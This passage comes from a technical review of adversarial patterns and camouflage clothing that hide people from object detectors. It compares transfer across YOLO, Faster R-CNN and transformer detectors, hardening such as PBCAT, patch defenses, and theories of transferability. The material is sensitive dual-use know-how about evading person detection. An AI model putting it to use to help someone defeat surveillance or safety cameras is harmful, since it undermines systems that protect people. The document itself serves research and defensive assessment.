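*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the same Fraunhofer institute as the 28-detector study, tests a different kind of pattern, which looks like angular military camouflage in a small, fixed set of colors. The researchers used software to replace all the clothing of computer-generated people with the pattern, and compared each result with that of an unoptimized pattern in the same colors. This control is unusually good because it matches the attack in area, palette and general style.

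The patterns came from one surrogate, YOLOv10b, in five color palettes. Across targets from YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLOv12, they lowered AP by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the unoptimized camouflage. AP fell by 0.51 for YOLOv10s and 0.50 for YOLOv9s, but by only 0.27 for YOLOv12n and 0.18 for YOLOv9e, the most resistant model. The loss on YOLOv10b itself was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the palette, so the average loss on the targets was about the same as on the surrogate.

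That transfer to recent YOLO models is much stronger than Huang and colleagues measured for the older patterns. But the surrogate was also a recent YOLO, and the pattern covered all of the clothing. Coverage seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers pasted their patterns onto people in COCO photographs as ordinary patches, AP fell by only 0.02 to 0.07, whether they had optimized the patterns as patches or as clothing.

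The size of the drop can also be misleading. The smallest model in a YOLO generation scored about 20 points lower than the largest even when people wore the unoptimized camouflage. A small model can therefore show a modest drop because it had less accuracy to lose, and still end up with the lower score. The paper includes a caution about its transfer results because all the patterns came from a single surrogate. All the target detectors were also from the YOLO series, so the results don't resolve the dispute over Faster R-CNN.

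### What software tests cannot show

In a pasted test, software uses each person's known position to place the pattern at a suitable size. Bayer and colleagues, for example, placed every pattern at the center of the person's annotated box. Such tests leave out the effects of photographing a printed pattern, of hands or bags covering it, and of fading. Cheng and colleagues simulated some of these disturbances on YOLOv2, the surrogate used to make the patterns they tested. With AdvPatch, AP was 18.55 when the pattern was pasted cleanly, 32.87 after simulated changes in lighting, noise and rotation, and 74.72 when random pieces also covered 30 percent of the pattern. These disturbances weakened the pattern even on its own surrogate, and any loss in transfer adds to that. AdvSerial renders its pattern onto a moving 3D garment, which accounts for folds and viewing angles but still uses simulated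 cloth and light. The camouflage tests only filled the clothed areas of each image with parts of the flat pattern and did not model folds.

The detectors in these matrices differ in architecture but share training data. Wu and colleagues, Bayer and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and the camouflage researchers all used models trained on COCO, so surrogate and target learned to detect people from the same photographs. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Staff and co-authors, which found that attacks on object detectors transferred better the more the detectors' training data overlapped. If that holds for person-hiding patterns, the published matrices overstate transfer to a commercial system trained on its own footage. They would be a better guide to transfer to a system that runs a downloaded model unchanged.

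Small models are also overrepresented. The YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 models that Huang and colleagues tested are all "nano" versions, the smallest their makers offer, and much of their work on YOLOv5 used the nano version too. They remark that models requiring more computation are generally more robust, but YOLOv12n, one of the lightest models in the set, resisted their patterns best. Elsewhere, though, YOLOv9s lost almost three times as much AP to the camouflage as the much larger YOLOv9e. Tests on nano models are relevant to security cameras with small processors, which may well run such models, but they are a poor guide to servers that run the largest versions.

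Most of the numbers come from groups comparing their own patterns with older ones, and the older ones are not always tested fairly. Cheng and colleagues extracted Wu and colleagues' pattern from the published paper. In their test on COCO photographs, it left YOLOv2 with an AP of 64.73 on a scale where 100 means no effect. Wu and colleagues had measured a fall from 63.6 to 10.7 for their YOLOv2 pattern, which leaves about 17 percent of the original value. Results for T-SEA also vary widely. On Inria photographs, Yan and colleagues found that it left YOLOv2 at 1.73, while Cheng and colleagues reported 20.21. Differences in the size and placement of the patterns may explain these gaps, but someone who reads only one of the papers would not know about them.

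Few tests come from groups with no attack of their own to promote. The largest, by Bayer and colleagues, covers 28 detectors. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) tested YOLOv2 against three attacks from other groups, with the patch in a corner of the image instead of on the person. The attack that was most effective at hiding people elsewhere in the image lowered person AP from 76.13 to 59.36. With a different set of weights on the same architecture, AP under this attack was 75.55, and the attack had almost no effect.

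## Retrained, fine-tuned and hardened versions of the same detector

Labarbarie and colleagues tested an attack that failed when only the detector's weights changed, so a pattern can fail even if its maker guessed the right architecture. Developers may change the weights by training the same design again from scratch, training it on different images, or fine-tuning it, which means continuing from the existing weights with new footage, such as recordings from the camera's site. They may also use adversarial training, in which the detector trains on attacked images so that it learns to find people despite a pattern. Only adversarial training is intended to stop patterns, though any of the others might do so by accident.

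### The same design trained again from scratch

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of each of the four detectors in their matrix and tested every pattern on both that copy and the public one. The table gives person AP for the pattern made on the public copy of each detector.

| Target | No pattern | Grey control | Pattern made on the public copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4, public | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 |
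| R50-C4, retrained | 78.7 | 49.6 | 24.5 |
| R50-FPN, public | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 |
| R50-FPN, retrained | 82.1 | 50.8 | 19.6 |
| YOLOv2, public | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv2, retrained | 62.7 | 47.1 | 7.5 |
| YOLOv3, public | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv3, retrained | 74.5 | 57.5 | 36.1 |

The group concluded that all patterns transferred well to the corresponding retrained models. The results support this for three of the four designs. The group also made patterns on the retrained copies of the two Faster R-CNN models, so those pairs have transfer ratios. The ratio is 0.98 from the public model to the retrained copy for both designs, and 0.96 and 0.93 in the other direction. The YOLOv2 pattern works even better on the retrained copy than on the model it was made for. This is because the retrained copy is easier to fool, since the R50-FPN pattern also leaves it at 12.9, compared with 22.6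 for the public YOLOv2.

YOLOv3 does not fit the conclusion. Its pattern lowers the public copy's AP by 47.8 points more than plain grey does, but the retrained copy's by only 21.4 points more, so retraining removed more than half of the effect. The group may have counted this as a success because the pattern reduced the retrained model's AP to 36.1, less than half its normal score. However, plain grey alone accounts for 17 of the 38.4 points lost.

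Other patterns did as well or better on the retrained YOLOv3. The YOLOv2 pattern left it at 25.7, and one made on the retrained R50-FPN left it at 36.9, about the same as the pattern made on the original YOLOv3. Sharing the target's architecture therefore gave almost no advantage here. Wu and colleagues made no pattern on the retrained YOLOv3, so the exact transfer ratio is unknown. But such a pattern should do at least as well as the YOLOv2 one, which would make the ratio about 0.67 or lower.

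The normal scores suggest a possible explanation. Three of the retrained copies score within a point of the public version, but YOLOv3 scores 7.1 points lower, so the group probably did not reproduce YOLOv3's original training closely. Patterns may keep working when the training is repeated faithfully but work less well when the procedure changes. This is only a guess, because there is one retrained copy per design and only one failure.

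### Training on other data

Wu and colleagues also tested their COCO patterns on Inria images, using versions of R50-C4 and R50-FPN trained on Pascal VOC, an older photograph collection with 20 object classes instead of COCO's 80. The patterns still lowered person AP, and those made on several detectors at once lowered it by large margins. They published these results only as a chart. In two related tests they kept the COCO-trained detectors and changed only the photographs, which shows that a pattern works in new scenes but not that it works on a retrained detector.

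On the same Inria images, the VOC-trained models were less robust than the COCO-trained ones. A large drop on a VOC-trained model may therefore reflect the model's weakness more than good transfer. Patterns made on the VOC-trained models would have distinguished these two explanations, but the comparison did not include any.

New training data often bring a new list of classes, but another result from the same paper suggests that a pattern can still work after such a change. On VOC images, two patterns, one designed to hide buses and one designed to hide horses, each lowered person AP to 16.0, compared with 35.8 for grey and 5.5 for a pattern designed to hide people. Relative to grey, the bus and horse patterns each reduced person AP by about two thirds as much as the person pattern did.

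The link between overlapping training data and stronger transfer comes from *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (2021), by Staff and co-authors. According to Bayer and colleagues, Staff's group used a method called targeted objectness gradient to attack detectors trained on separate datasets. The attack was not a worn pattern, so the effect may not be the same size on clothing. The two results from Wu's group are also reasons to put less weight on overlap. Patterns kept an effect on models trained on VOC, and the YOLOv3 pattern lost half of its effect on a copy apparently trained on the same dataset as the original.

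### Fine-tuning, vendor updates and compressed models

A fine-tuned detector starts from the old weights, so it might stay closer to the original than a model trained from scratch, and patterns made for the original might work better on it. The nearest test is in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), a study of clothing that hides people from thermal cameras. Zhu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv9 on three public thermal datasets and measured the attack success rate (ASR) in simulation each time.

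| Dataset used for fine-tuning | Optimized pattern | Random arrangement | Ordinary clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR_ADAS_1_3 | 86.38 | 38.19 | 4.65 |
| KAIST | 83.27 | 36.71 | 6.59 |
| FLIR_ADAS_v2 | 85.58 | 38.27 | 5.31 |

The paper does not make clear whether the optimized pattern was the same in all three rows. If the researchers computed a new pattern for each detector, the table contains no evidence about transfer. If they used the same pattern throughout, fine-tuning on other footage hardly weakened it, but two of the three datasets come from the same camera company, and the background scenes changed along with the detector.

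Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested the same pattern on an installed system before and after fine-tuning on the site's own footage or a routine vendor update. They also did not test compressed copies, in which a vendor stores the weights less precisely or removes some of them so that the model fits on a camera's processor. The hardening studies below did not test these cases either. An assessor can reason only from the retrained models, for which the results were mixed. Replacing the weights halved the effect of one pattern but left another detector slightly easier to fool. An assessor should therefore run the pattern again after an update rather than rely on the earlier test result.

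### Old patterns and recomputed patterns

After a detector is hardened, a tester can photograph a shirt that fooled the original version, or compute a new pattern against the hardened weights. Only the first test measures transfer. The second is a white-box attack and measures how far the hardened model can still be fooled. If the optimization works properly, the new pattern should hide the wearer from that model at least as well as the old one. Papers report both results as "robustness", so the two are easy to confuse.

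*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an early defense now mainly of historical interest, illustrates the difference. The group added a "patch" class to YOLOv2 and trained the model, Ad-YOLO, to draw a box around the pattern as well as the person. They used 160 patterns for training and 40 for testing. With these unseen patterns on unseen people, person AP was 77.82, compared with 86.91 on ordinary images. This old-pattern test was easy because the 200 patterns were snapshots from only 20 optimization runs. The paper does not say that the group held out whole runs, so a test pattern may be a slightly earlier or later state of one used in training.

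The group also computed new patterns against each model, which left ordinary YOLOv2 at 33.93 and Ad-YOLO at 80.31. The Ad-YOLO figure is suspicious because the new patterns did less damage than the old ones, so the optimization had evidently not found the model's weak points. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, rebuilt the defense on Faster R-CNN and attacked it with a newly computed AdvPatch. AP was 39.0, hardly better than the undefended detector's 37.3. Because they used a different detector, this does not directly refute the YOLOv2 result, but it gives little reason to trust that result.

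### Adversarial training with PBCAT

PBCAT is a form of adversarial training. During training, it finds small blocks inside each object's box where changes would most increase the detector's error, and alters them strongly. It also adds a change across the whole image that is too faint to see. Both parts seem to help. In the group's tests, training on square patches alone left AP at 35.4 under a recomputed AdvPatch, slightly worse than no hardening. Adding the faint change raised AP to 72.8, and choosing the blocks by their effect on the error raised it to 77.6.

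The paper contains both old-pattern and recomputed tests on Faster R-CNN. The figures are AP at an overlap of 0.5.

| Pattern | Computed against | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Ordinary model only | 31.7 | 90.9 |
| NatPatch, a natural-looking pattern | Ordinary model only | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| AdvPatch | Each model separately | 37.3 | 77.6 |
| AdvTexture, on clothing | Each model separately | 0.2 | 60.2 |
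| AdvCaT, camouflage-like clothing | Each model separately | 0.3 | 56.4 |

Without any pattern, the ordinary model scores 96.2 on the Inria images used for the first three rows, and the hardened model scores 95.4. T-SEA lowers the ordinary model's score by 64.5 points and the hardened model's by 4.5. NatPatch lowers them by 41.8 and 9.1 points. Li and colleagues report no grey control, so some of the hardened model's remaining loss may come from covering the torso, and the transfer ratio cannot be calculated. This is still the clearest published case of hardening that makes existing patterns nearly useless. The recomputed attacks lower the hardened model's score more, especially those that cover all the clothing, but it still finds many of the people whom the ordinary model misses almost entirely.

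The benefit depends on the architecture. Under a recomputed AdvPatch, hardening raised the score of DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 2.4 to 56.3, but that of FCOS only from 53.9 to 58.0. An older form of adversarial training, which uses only faint changes, lowered FCOS to 29.9. The group did not harden any YOLO model because the method needs an adversarially trained backbone and none was available for YOLO. The strong result against old patterns comes from Faster R-CNN alone, whereas most patterns in the transfer literature were made on YOLO.

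Li and colleagues also tested patterns made against one hardened detector on the other two. On hardened Faster R-CNN, the FCOS and DN-DETR patterns left AP at 80.7 and 83.1, so they were a little weaker than the pattern made against that detector itself, which left 77.6. On hardened DN-DETR, the FCOS pattern left AP at 59.9, close to the 56.3 left by DN-DETR's own pattern. The table's layout is ambiguous, and these figures follow the reading that agrees with the paper's text. Hardening thus protects a detector well against patterns made on an ordinary surrogate, but it may protect much less against patterns made on a hardened one.

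### Defenses placed in front of the detector

Many defenses leave the detector's weights unchanged and add a step that finds a suspected pattern and paints over it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compared eleven defenses, most of them of this type, on eleven detectors. The main comparison used patterns made against the undefended detectors, not patterns adapted to the defenses. Person AP averaged 30.74 without a defense and 76.53 with the best one, NutNet. It was 92.70 on images without patterns, according to the paper's supplement, so NutNet recovered about three quarters of the loss.

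Li and colleagues also tested several of these defenses, recomputing AdvPatch with the defense in place. Both groups used Faster R-CNN.

| Defense | AP, old patterns (Zheng and colleagues) | AP, recomputed pattern (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.81 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.55 | 24.1 |
| Ad-YOLO, adapted | 72.77 | 39.0 |
| Jedi | 68.08 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.78 | 57.1 |

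The columns are not strictly comparable because the old-pattern column averages eight attacks on images from Inria and COCO, the other column has one attack on Inria, and the two groups adapted some defenses differently. But the ranking changes too much for those differences to be the likely cause. NAPGuard is the best of the five against old patterns but keeps only a small advantage over no defense against an attack adapted to it, and LGS does worse than no defense.

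Zheng and colleagues also ran recomputed attacks and found that many defenses, including SAC, failed. PAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model, resisted them well. They could not calculate gradients through that model and had to attack it indirectly, so PAD may have done well partly because the attack was weaker. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for live video, and it sometimes mistook people for patterns in photographs of printed patterns.

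Old patterns can also defeat a defense that was not trained on similar ones. With the original SAC, the pattern of Wu and colleagues left person AP at 4.17. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a broad collection that did not include this pattern, AP rose to 71.29. The same retraining raised AP with Ad-YOLO only from 18.29 to 22.36. Retraining can also lower AP. The supplement reports that AP with NAPGuard on Wu's pattern fell from 52.21 to 43.85 when NAPGuard was trained on Apricot, an older and smaller collection.

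### Adversarial training against thermal clothing

Adversarial training helped much less in the thermal clothing study than in PBCAT. Zhu and colleagues trained YOLOv9 on one attacked image for every nine ordinary ones, and the ASR fell only from 86.38 to 75.10 percent. They appear to have reused the pattern they had made against the unhardened model, so this is probably a transfer result. They ran the test in simulation, not with the physical garment.

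The small share of attacked images may explain part of the difference from PBCAT, which altered about half of all objects during training. Zhu's group found a larger share impractical because it lowered AP on ordinary images by more than 10 percent. The thermal pattern also covers the front, back and sides of the clothing, while the old patterns in the PBCAT test were patches. The thermal study measures ASR at a confidence threshold of 0.7, so it misses smaller gains in confidence that AP would partly reflect.

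Training on randomly arranged thermal patches lowered the attack success rate by 9.18 points, almost as much as the 11.28 points from training on optimized arrangements. Most of this modest gain may therefore have come from training on patched clothing of any kind, rather than from learning to resist the optimized arrangement.

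## Explanations of why patterns transfer or fail to

A pattern made on YOLOv2 can work almost as well on YOLOv3, but a pattern made on YOLOv3 can lose more than half its effect on a retrained copy of YOLOv3. Most theory about such differences comes from experiments on classifiers with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to change the classifier's answer. Researchers have applied several of these ideas to detectors, but have tested few of them by changing one factor at a time.

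### Directions shared by two classifiers

An image can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. A small change to the image is a step in some direction, and an attack succeeds if the step crosses the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts the directions that fool one model and checks how many also fool another. It counts only directions at right angles to one another, so that none is a combination of the others. If the classifier's error rises roughly linearly, at most $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can each achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the steepest possible rise. For $\alpha = 1/5$, the limit is 25.

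The group found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the first of two simple networks that classify handwritten digits, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. Two convolutional networks, which are closer in design to most detectors, shared far fewer directions. Only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions that fooled the first also fooled the second. Even so, a random mixture of the directions fooled the second convolutional network 63 percent of the time.

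The group also measured that, in most directions, the decision boundaries of two models lay closer to each other than to the original image, so an attack that slightly overshoots the first boundary will usually cross the second. An early form of adversarial training moved the boundary only slightly, increasing the average gap between the two models' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, while the attacks took steps of length 5.

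Attacks can fail to transfer between two models even when both are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60 percent of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Only the quadratic model could use this clue. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks no longer transferred in either direction. Because the added clue was the only change, this is good evidence that transfer depends on whether two models rely on the same clues.

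### Predictive features that models learn in common

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why separately trained models should share weaknesses. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

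$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

Some features are predictive but fragile, and ordinary training uses them because it rewards accuracy alone. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, so an attack that reverses those features in one model should also affect the other.

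To show that such features exist, the group changed each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then gave it that wrong label. An image labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached 63.3 percent accuracy when the wrong labels were random and 43.7 percent when each class always received the same wrong label, compared with 95.3 percent after ordinary training. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

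The link to transfer is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on mislabeled images made with one network, ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, though this is a correlation across only five architectures. The paper also cites Nakkiran, who made adversarial changes that do not transfer and found that a classifier could learn little from them, which supports the link.

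Other researchers accept only part of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are truly useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for other causes. A pattern that exploits such a bug should stop working when the weights change, as happened in the test by Labarbarie and colleagues. Shared features better explain an effect that survives both new weights and a new architecture.

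### Gradient alignment and surrogate complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of shared weaknesses into a quantity that a tester can calculate. A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss lists how strongly each pixel affects it. Let $\nabla\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's gradient for an image and $\nabla\ell$ the target's. The alignment of the two models is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

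$$R=\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\,\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2\;\|\nabla\ell\|_2}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels. The surrogate's gradient is (0, 2), so only the second pixel affects its loss. The target's gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5. An attacker who sees only the surrogate increases the second pixel by one unit, which raises the target's loss by about 3. An attacker who could see the target would change both pixels in the proportion 4 to 3, and a step of the same length would raise the loss by about 5. The surrogate's attack achieves 3/5 of the possible effect, so $R$ is 0.6. If the surrogate's gradient were (3, −4), $R$ would be 0 and a small step would have almost no effect on the target's loss.

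In this theory, a target with large gradients is also easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Attacks are less reliable if the surrogate's loss changes a lot when it is retrained on fresh data, because the weak point the attacker found may be specific to that one training run.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell 8s from 9s and on detectors of Android malware. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex model and a simpler one, mostly by changing a penalty that keeps the model's function smooth. Alignment correlated with how much of the white-box attack's effect the transferred attack achieved, and attacks built on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average. They warn that comparing complexity makes sense only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

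Alignment is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain the disputed asymmetries between detectors. In the two-pixel example, an attack made on the target would also achieve 0.6 of the possible effect on the surrogate. If only alignment mattered, the transfer ratios from YOLOv2 to the Faster R-CNN model R50-FPN and in the reverse direction would be about equal. In the matrix of Wu and colleagues, they are 1.08 and 0.68. A ratio above 1 is impossible under the straight-line approximation, because no attack can beat one along the target's own gradient. Demontis and colleagues saw the same thing in attacks that tamper with training data, and they explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the optimization to a better solution than the target itself would.

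These results all concern classifiers, and the theory concerns small changes to the input. A pattern replaces every pixel in part of an image, and it must work on many people and lower many scores at once. The straight-line approximation can hold for larger changes if the model's function curves little, but Wu and colleagues and Bayer and colleagues do not report gradient alignment for their detectors. The theory therefore suggests what to look for in a detector but does not predict transfer rates.

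### Tests on detectors that changed one factor

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest single-factor test. They photographed people holding a poster of the YOLOv2 pattern upright and upside down. Turning the poster changes only how its colors and shapes are arranged on the body. The upside-down pattern performed poorly, so Wu and colleagues concluded that their patterns exploit specialized behavior the detector has learned, rather than a general weakness to any texture of similar shape and scale.

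The control rules out covering, color and general busyness as sufficient explanations, but it does not identify which part of the arrangement matters. The optimization presumably never rotated the pattern 180 degrees, so it did not favor patterns that also work upside down. The results are also available only as a chart of photographed trials, in which pose and light can vary slightly between posters. The upright pattern also lowers AP on detectors that were not used to make it, so those detectors probably respond to some of the same arrangement.

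Results from Cheng and colleagues also suggest that a pattern's effect depends on its arrangement as a whole. When they covered a random tenth of AdvPatch in software, YOLOv2's AP rose from 32.87 to 51.47, a far larger loss of effect than the missing area would suggest. They call this self-coupling, meaning that each part of the pattern works only together with the others. They repeatedly erased random blocks while optimizing their own pattern, DePatch, and covering a tenth of the finished pattern raised AP only from 20.06 to 22.35. DePatch's transfer results do not show whether less interdependent patterns transfer better, because DePatch also uses a different objective from the older patterns.

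Wu and colleagues also optimized a YOLOv2 pattern on images from Inria instead of COCO, changing only the photographs. As a poster, the pattern worked impressively well against YOLOv2 but did not transfer as well to the other detectors. The choice of photographs alone can thus tie a pattern more closely to its surrogate.

In another variant, which bears on the asymmetry between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, the group took a pattern optimized on YOLOv2 and continued to optimize it on R50-FPN. The table gives person AP measured in software.

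| Pattern | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Made on YOLOv2, then continued on R50-FPN | 25.6 | 24.2 | 18.9 | 31.6 |
| Made on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |

The extra optimization should have made the pattern stronger against R50-FPN, the Faster R-CNN model it was being tuned on. Instead, the pattern became weaker against that model and much weaker against both YOLO models. So the optimization on Faster R-CNN was working badly, perhaps because it used smaller images than the test did, although the group reports that the lower resolution gave more effective attacks. At least part of the asymmetry seems to come from how well the group could optimize on each surrogate, since a barrier between the two architectures would not explain the weaker result against R50-FPN.

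### Candidate boxes, scoring heads and objectives

Researchers suggested most other explanations for detectors after seeing their results. The oldest is the number of candidate boxes, which Wu and colleagues use to explain why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. This number alone does not predict transfer. If it did, a pattern that suppresses thousands of YOLO candidates would easily suppress the few hundred in RT-DETR, but Bayer and colleagues found RT-DETR especially resistant to patterns from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. YOLO26 would allow a better test, because a tester could run the same pattern through both of its output heads.

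The scoring head might matter because some detectors score general objectness and others score each class directly. A pattern that lowers objectness should hide many kinds of objects and transfer to other detectors that use an objectness score. Consistent with the first prediction, Wu and colleagues found that their pattern against people lowered AP more than plain grey did for all 20 classes in Pascal VOC photographs. It hid buses better than the pattern designed to hide them, with an AP of 13.5 compared with 18.4. The group suggests another reason, that people appear in photographs alongside most other objects. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and it did not compare detectors with different scoring heads.

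The attack's objective also differed between models in the study by Bayer and colleagues. They suppressed the highest objectness score for YOLOv7, the highest class scores of both heads for YOLOv10, and the highest class score for the other models. This makes YOLOv7 and YOLOv10 hard to compare with the rest. But the objective alone can't explain why patterns from the larger YOLOv9 models transferred well while those from YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR transferred poorly, because all of these models had the same objective.

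### Shared backbones and training data

Detectors with the same type of backbone might extract similar features and share weaknesses, in which case patterns should transfer best between them. In the matrix of Wu and colleagues, the YOLOv2 pattern damages R50-FPN more than the R50-C4 pattern does, although R50-C4 and R50-FPN both have a ResNet-50 backbone. This result is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it, because the weak optimization on Faster R-CNN may be hiding a real advantage from sharing a backbone.

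The poster trials allow a cleaner comparison because FCOS and R50-FPN use the same type of backbone. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector and R50-FPN the most robust, so something outside the backbone must have made much of the difference. Wu and colleagues guessed that FCOS was vulnerable because a poster covers the middle of the body, where the detector's "center-ness" score should be highest. By that reasoning, any poster should work, but their ordinary control posters failed to fool FCOS. FCOS also resisted printed shirts, which cover the middle of the body too. Wu and colleagues guessed that this was because the shirts look more like the clothing in the training images, but they tested neither explanation.

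Shared training data fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues more naturally, because that theory attributes fragile features to the data. It predicts some transfer between any two accurate models trained on COCO, whatever their design, and less transfer as their training data diverge. The matrices are consistent with the first prediction, and the experiment by Staff and co-authors supports the second, though for a different kind of attack. The retrained YOLOv3 is harder for the theory to explain.

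### Surrogate size and the transformer asymmetry

Bayer and colleagues found that the larger models in a family usually made better surrogates, while Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates transferred better. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups mean different things by complexity. The neural networks of Demontis and colleagues had the same number of layers and neurons, and differed only in the penalty on their weights. A large detector has more layers or wider ones than a smaller model in the same family, but may still have a smoother loss.

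Another possible explanation is that larger models are more accurate, so they may learn more of the predictive features that other detectors also use. Accuracy would then predict transfer better than size does. RT-DETR does not fit this explanation well. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* introduced it, yet its patterns were among the weakest. Bayer and colleagues made ten patterns per detector, so a single unlucky pattern does not explain the ranking. But they compared finished models that differ in several ways besides size, and did not test why the larger ones did better.

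The same caution applies to the asymmetry between transformer and YOLO surrogates, because a plausible explanation fits only some of the results. A transformer may use the whole image when it scores a person. Patterns made on YOLO would then disturb too little of what the transformer uses, while patterns made on a transformer would have to disturb broader features that YOLO also needs. If so, patterns should transfer well from transformers to YOLO and poorly from YOLO to transformers. Huang and colleagues found this asymmetry with Deformable DETR, but the weak patterns made on RT-DETR do not fit the explanation.

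A simpler possible explanation for Huang and colleagues' results is the target's own vulnerability, the first of Demontis and colleagues' quantities. If Deformable DETR is harder to fool than YOLO with any pattern, raw success rates will look asymmetric even when the two models are equally well aligned. The transfer ratio would remove this effect. For RT-DETR, poor optimization remains the more likely cause.

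### Smooth and fine-grained patterns

Huang and colleagues argue that smooth patterns transfer better because fine detail tends to fit quirks of one model's decision boundary. They rely on earlier work by Dabouei and co-authors on smooth perturbations. If so, a smoother pattern should keep more of its effect on other detectors when the surrogate and objective are held constant. The transfer matrices do not test this because they vary the surrogate and the target but not the smoothness.

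Smooth patterns also have advantages unrelated to transfer. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of hiding aircraft from overhead cameras, favors smoothness because a camera can hardly capture sharp differences between neighboring pixels. Wu and colleagues add a small smoothness penalty because shrinking the pattern to fit a person leaves some of its pixels almost unused. If a smooth pattern does well against an unfamiliar detector when filmed, the gain may come from how well the camera captures it. The upside-down control also shows that smoothness is not enough, because a poster is just as smooth upside down.

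A related dispute is whether image classifiers rely more on texture or shape. Geirhos and co-authors found that they lean toward texture, while Burgert and co-authors found in more recent experiments that they depend mainly on local shape. Huang and colleagues cite both and side with shape, arguing that breaking up the shapes a detector looks for lowers its confidence more consistently than distracting it with texture does. The upside-down result fits an explanation based on arrangement somewhat better than one based on simple texture, because turning a poster upside down barely changes its texture. But a detector can also learn textures that have a right way up, so the result does not settle the question.

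### Heat maps and feature plots

Many papers support their explanations with pictures of what happens inside a model. Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's scores and confirmed that their pattern suppresses candidates across the body, but any pattern that hides someone from YOLOv2 must lower those scores, whatever the mechanism.

Huang and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which colors the regions of an image that contributed most to a model's score, according to the gradients. If the color disappears from a person who wears a pattern, the pattern may have removed features that the detector needed, or the map may have changed simply because the score fell. Lian and colleagues put their pattern in the background around an aircraft because such maps of unaltered images show that the detector uses that background. Success with this design would fit their reasoning, but it could also come from the pattern's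 size and closeness, since they note that larger and closer patterns work better and theirs is both.

Feature plots are even harder to interpret. Bayer and colleagues mapped the patterns with t-SNE, which preserves neighborhoods much better than long distances, so the weak patterns' distance from the center of the map means little. The features also come from Inception v3, a classifier the patterns were not made to attack. The map therefore shows which patterns have similar features in that classifier, and a detector may respond to something else.

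To establish a cause, a researcher would have to change the feature that a map or plot points to and predict the effect on a second detector. For example, if a heat map suggests that a pattern works by disrupting a detector's use of the shoulders, moving the pattern away from the shoulders should weaken it on every detector that also relies on them, while moving it the same distance in another direction should not.

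## Patterns optimized against several detectors at once

If a pattern fails on a second detector because it fits quirks of the first, an attacker can optimize it against both, hoping it will exploit only weaknesses they share. Published ensemble attacks often outperform patterns optimized on a single weak surrogate, but several do worse than a pattern optimized on YOLOv2 alone.

### Universal patterns and ensemble attacks

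A universal pattern can be computed from many images with only one detector, whereas an ensemble attack needs several. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) used thousands of COCO photographs and a single model, YOLOv3, to compute patterns that make objects vanish from anywhere in the image. On 5,000 other photographs, their best method hid an average of 73.5 percent of the objects that YOLOv3 still detected when the image contained a plain white patch instead. The patterns are therefore universal, but the group did not test them on any other detector.

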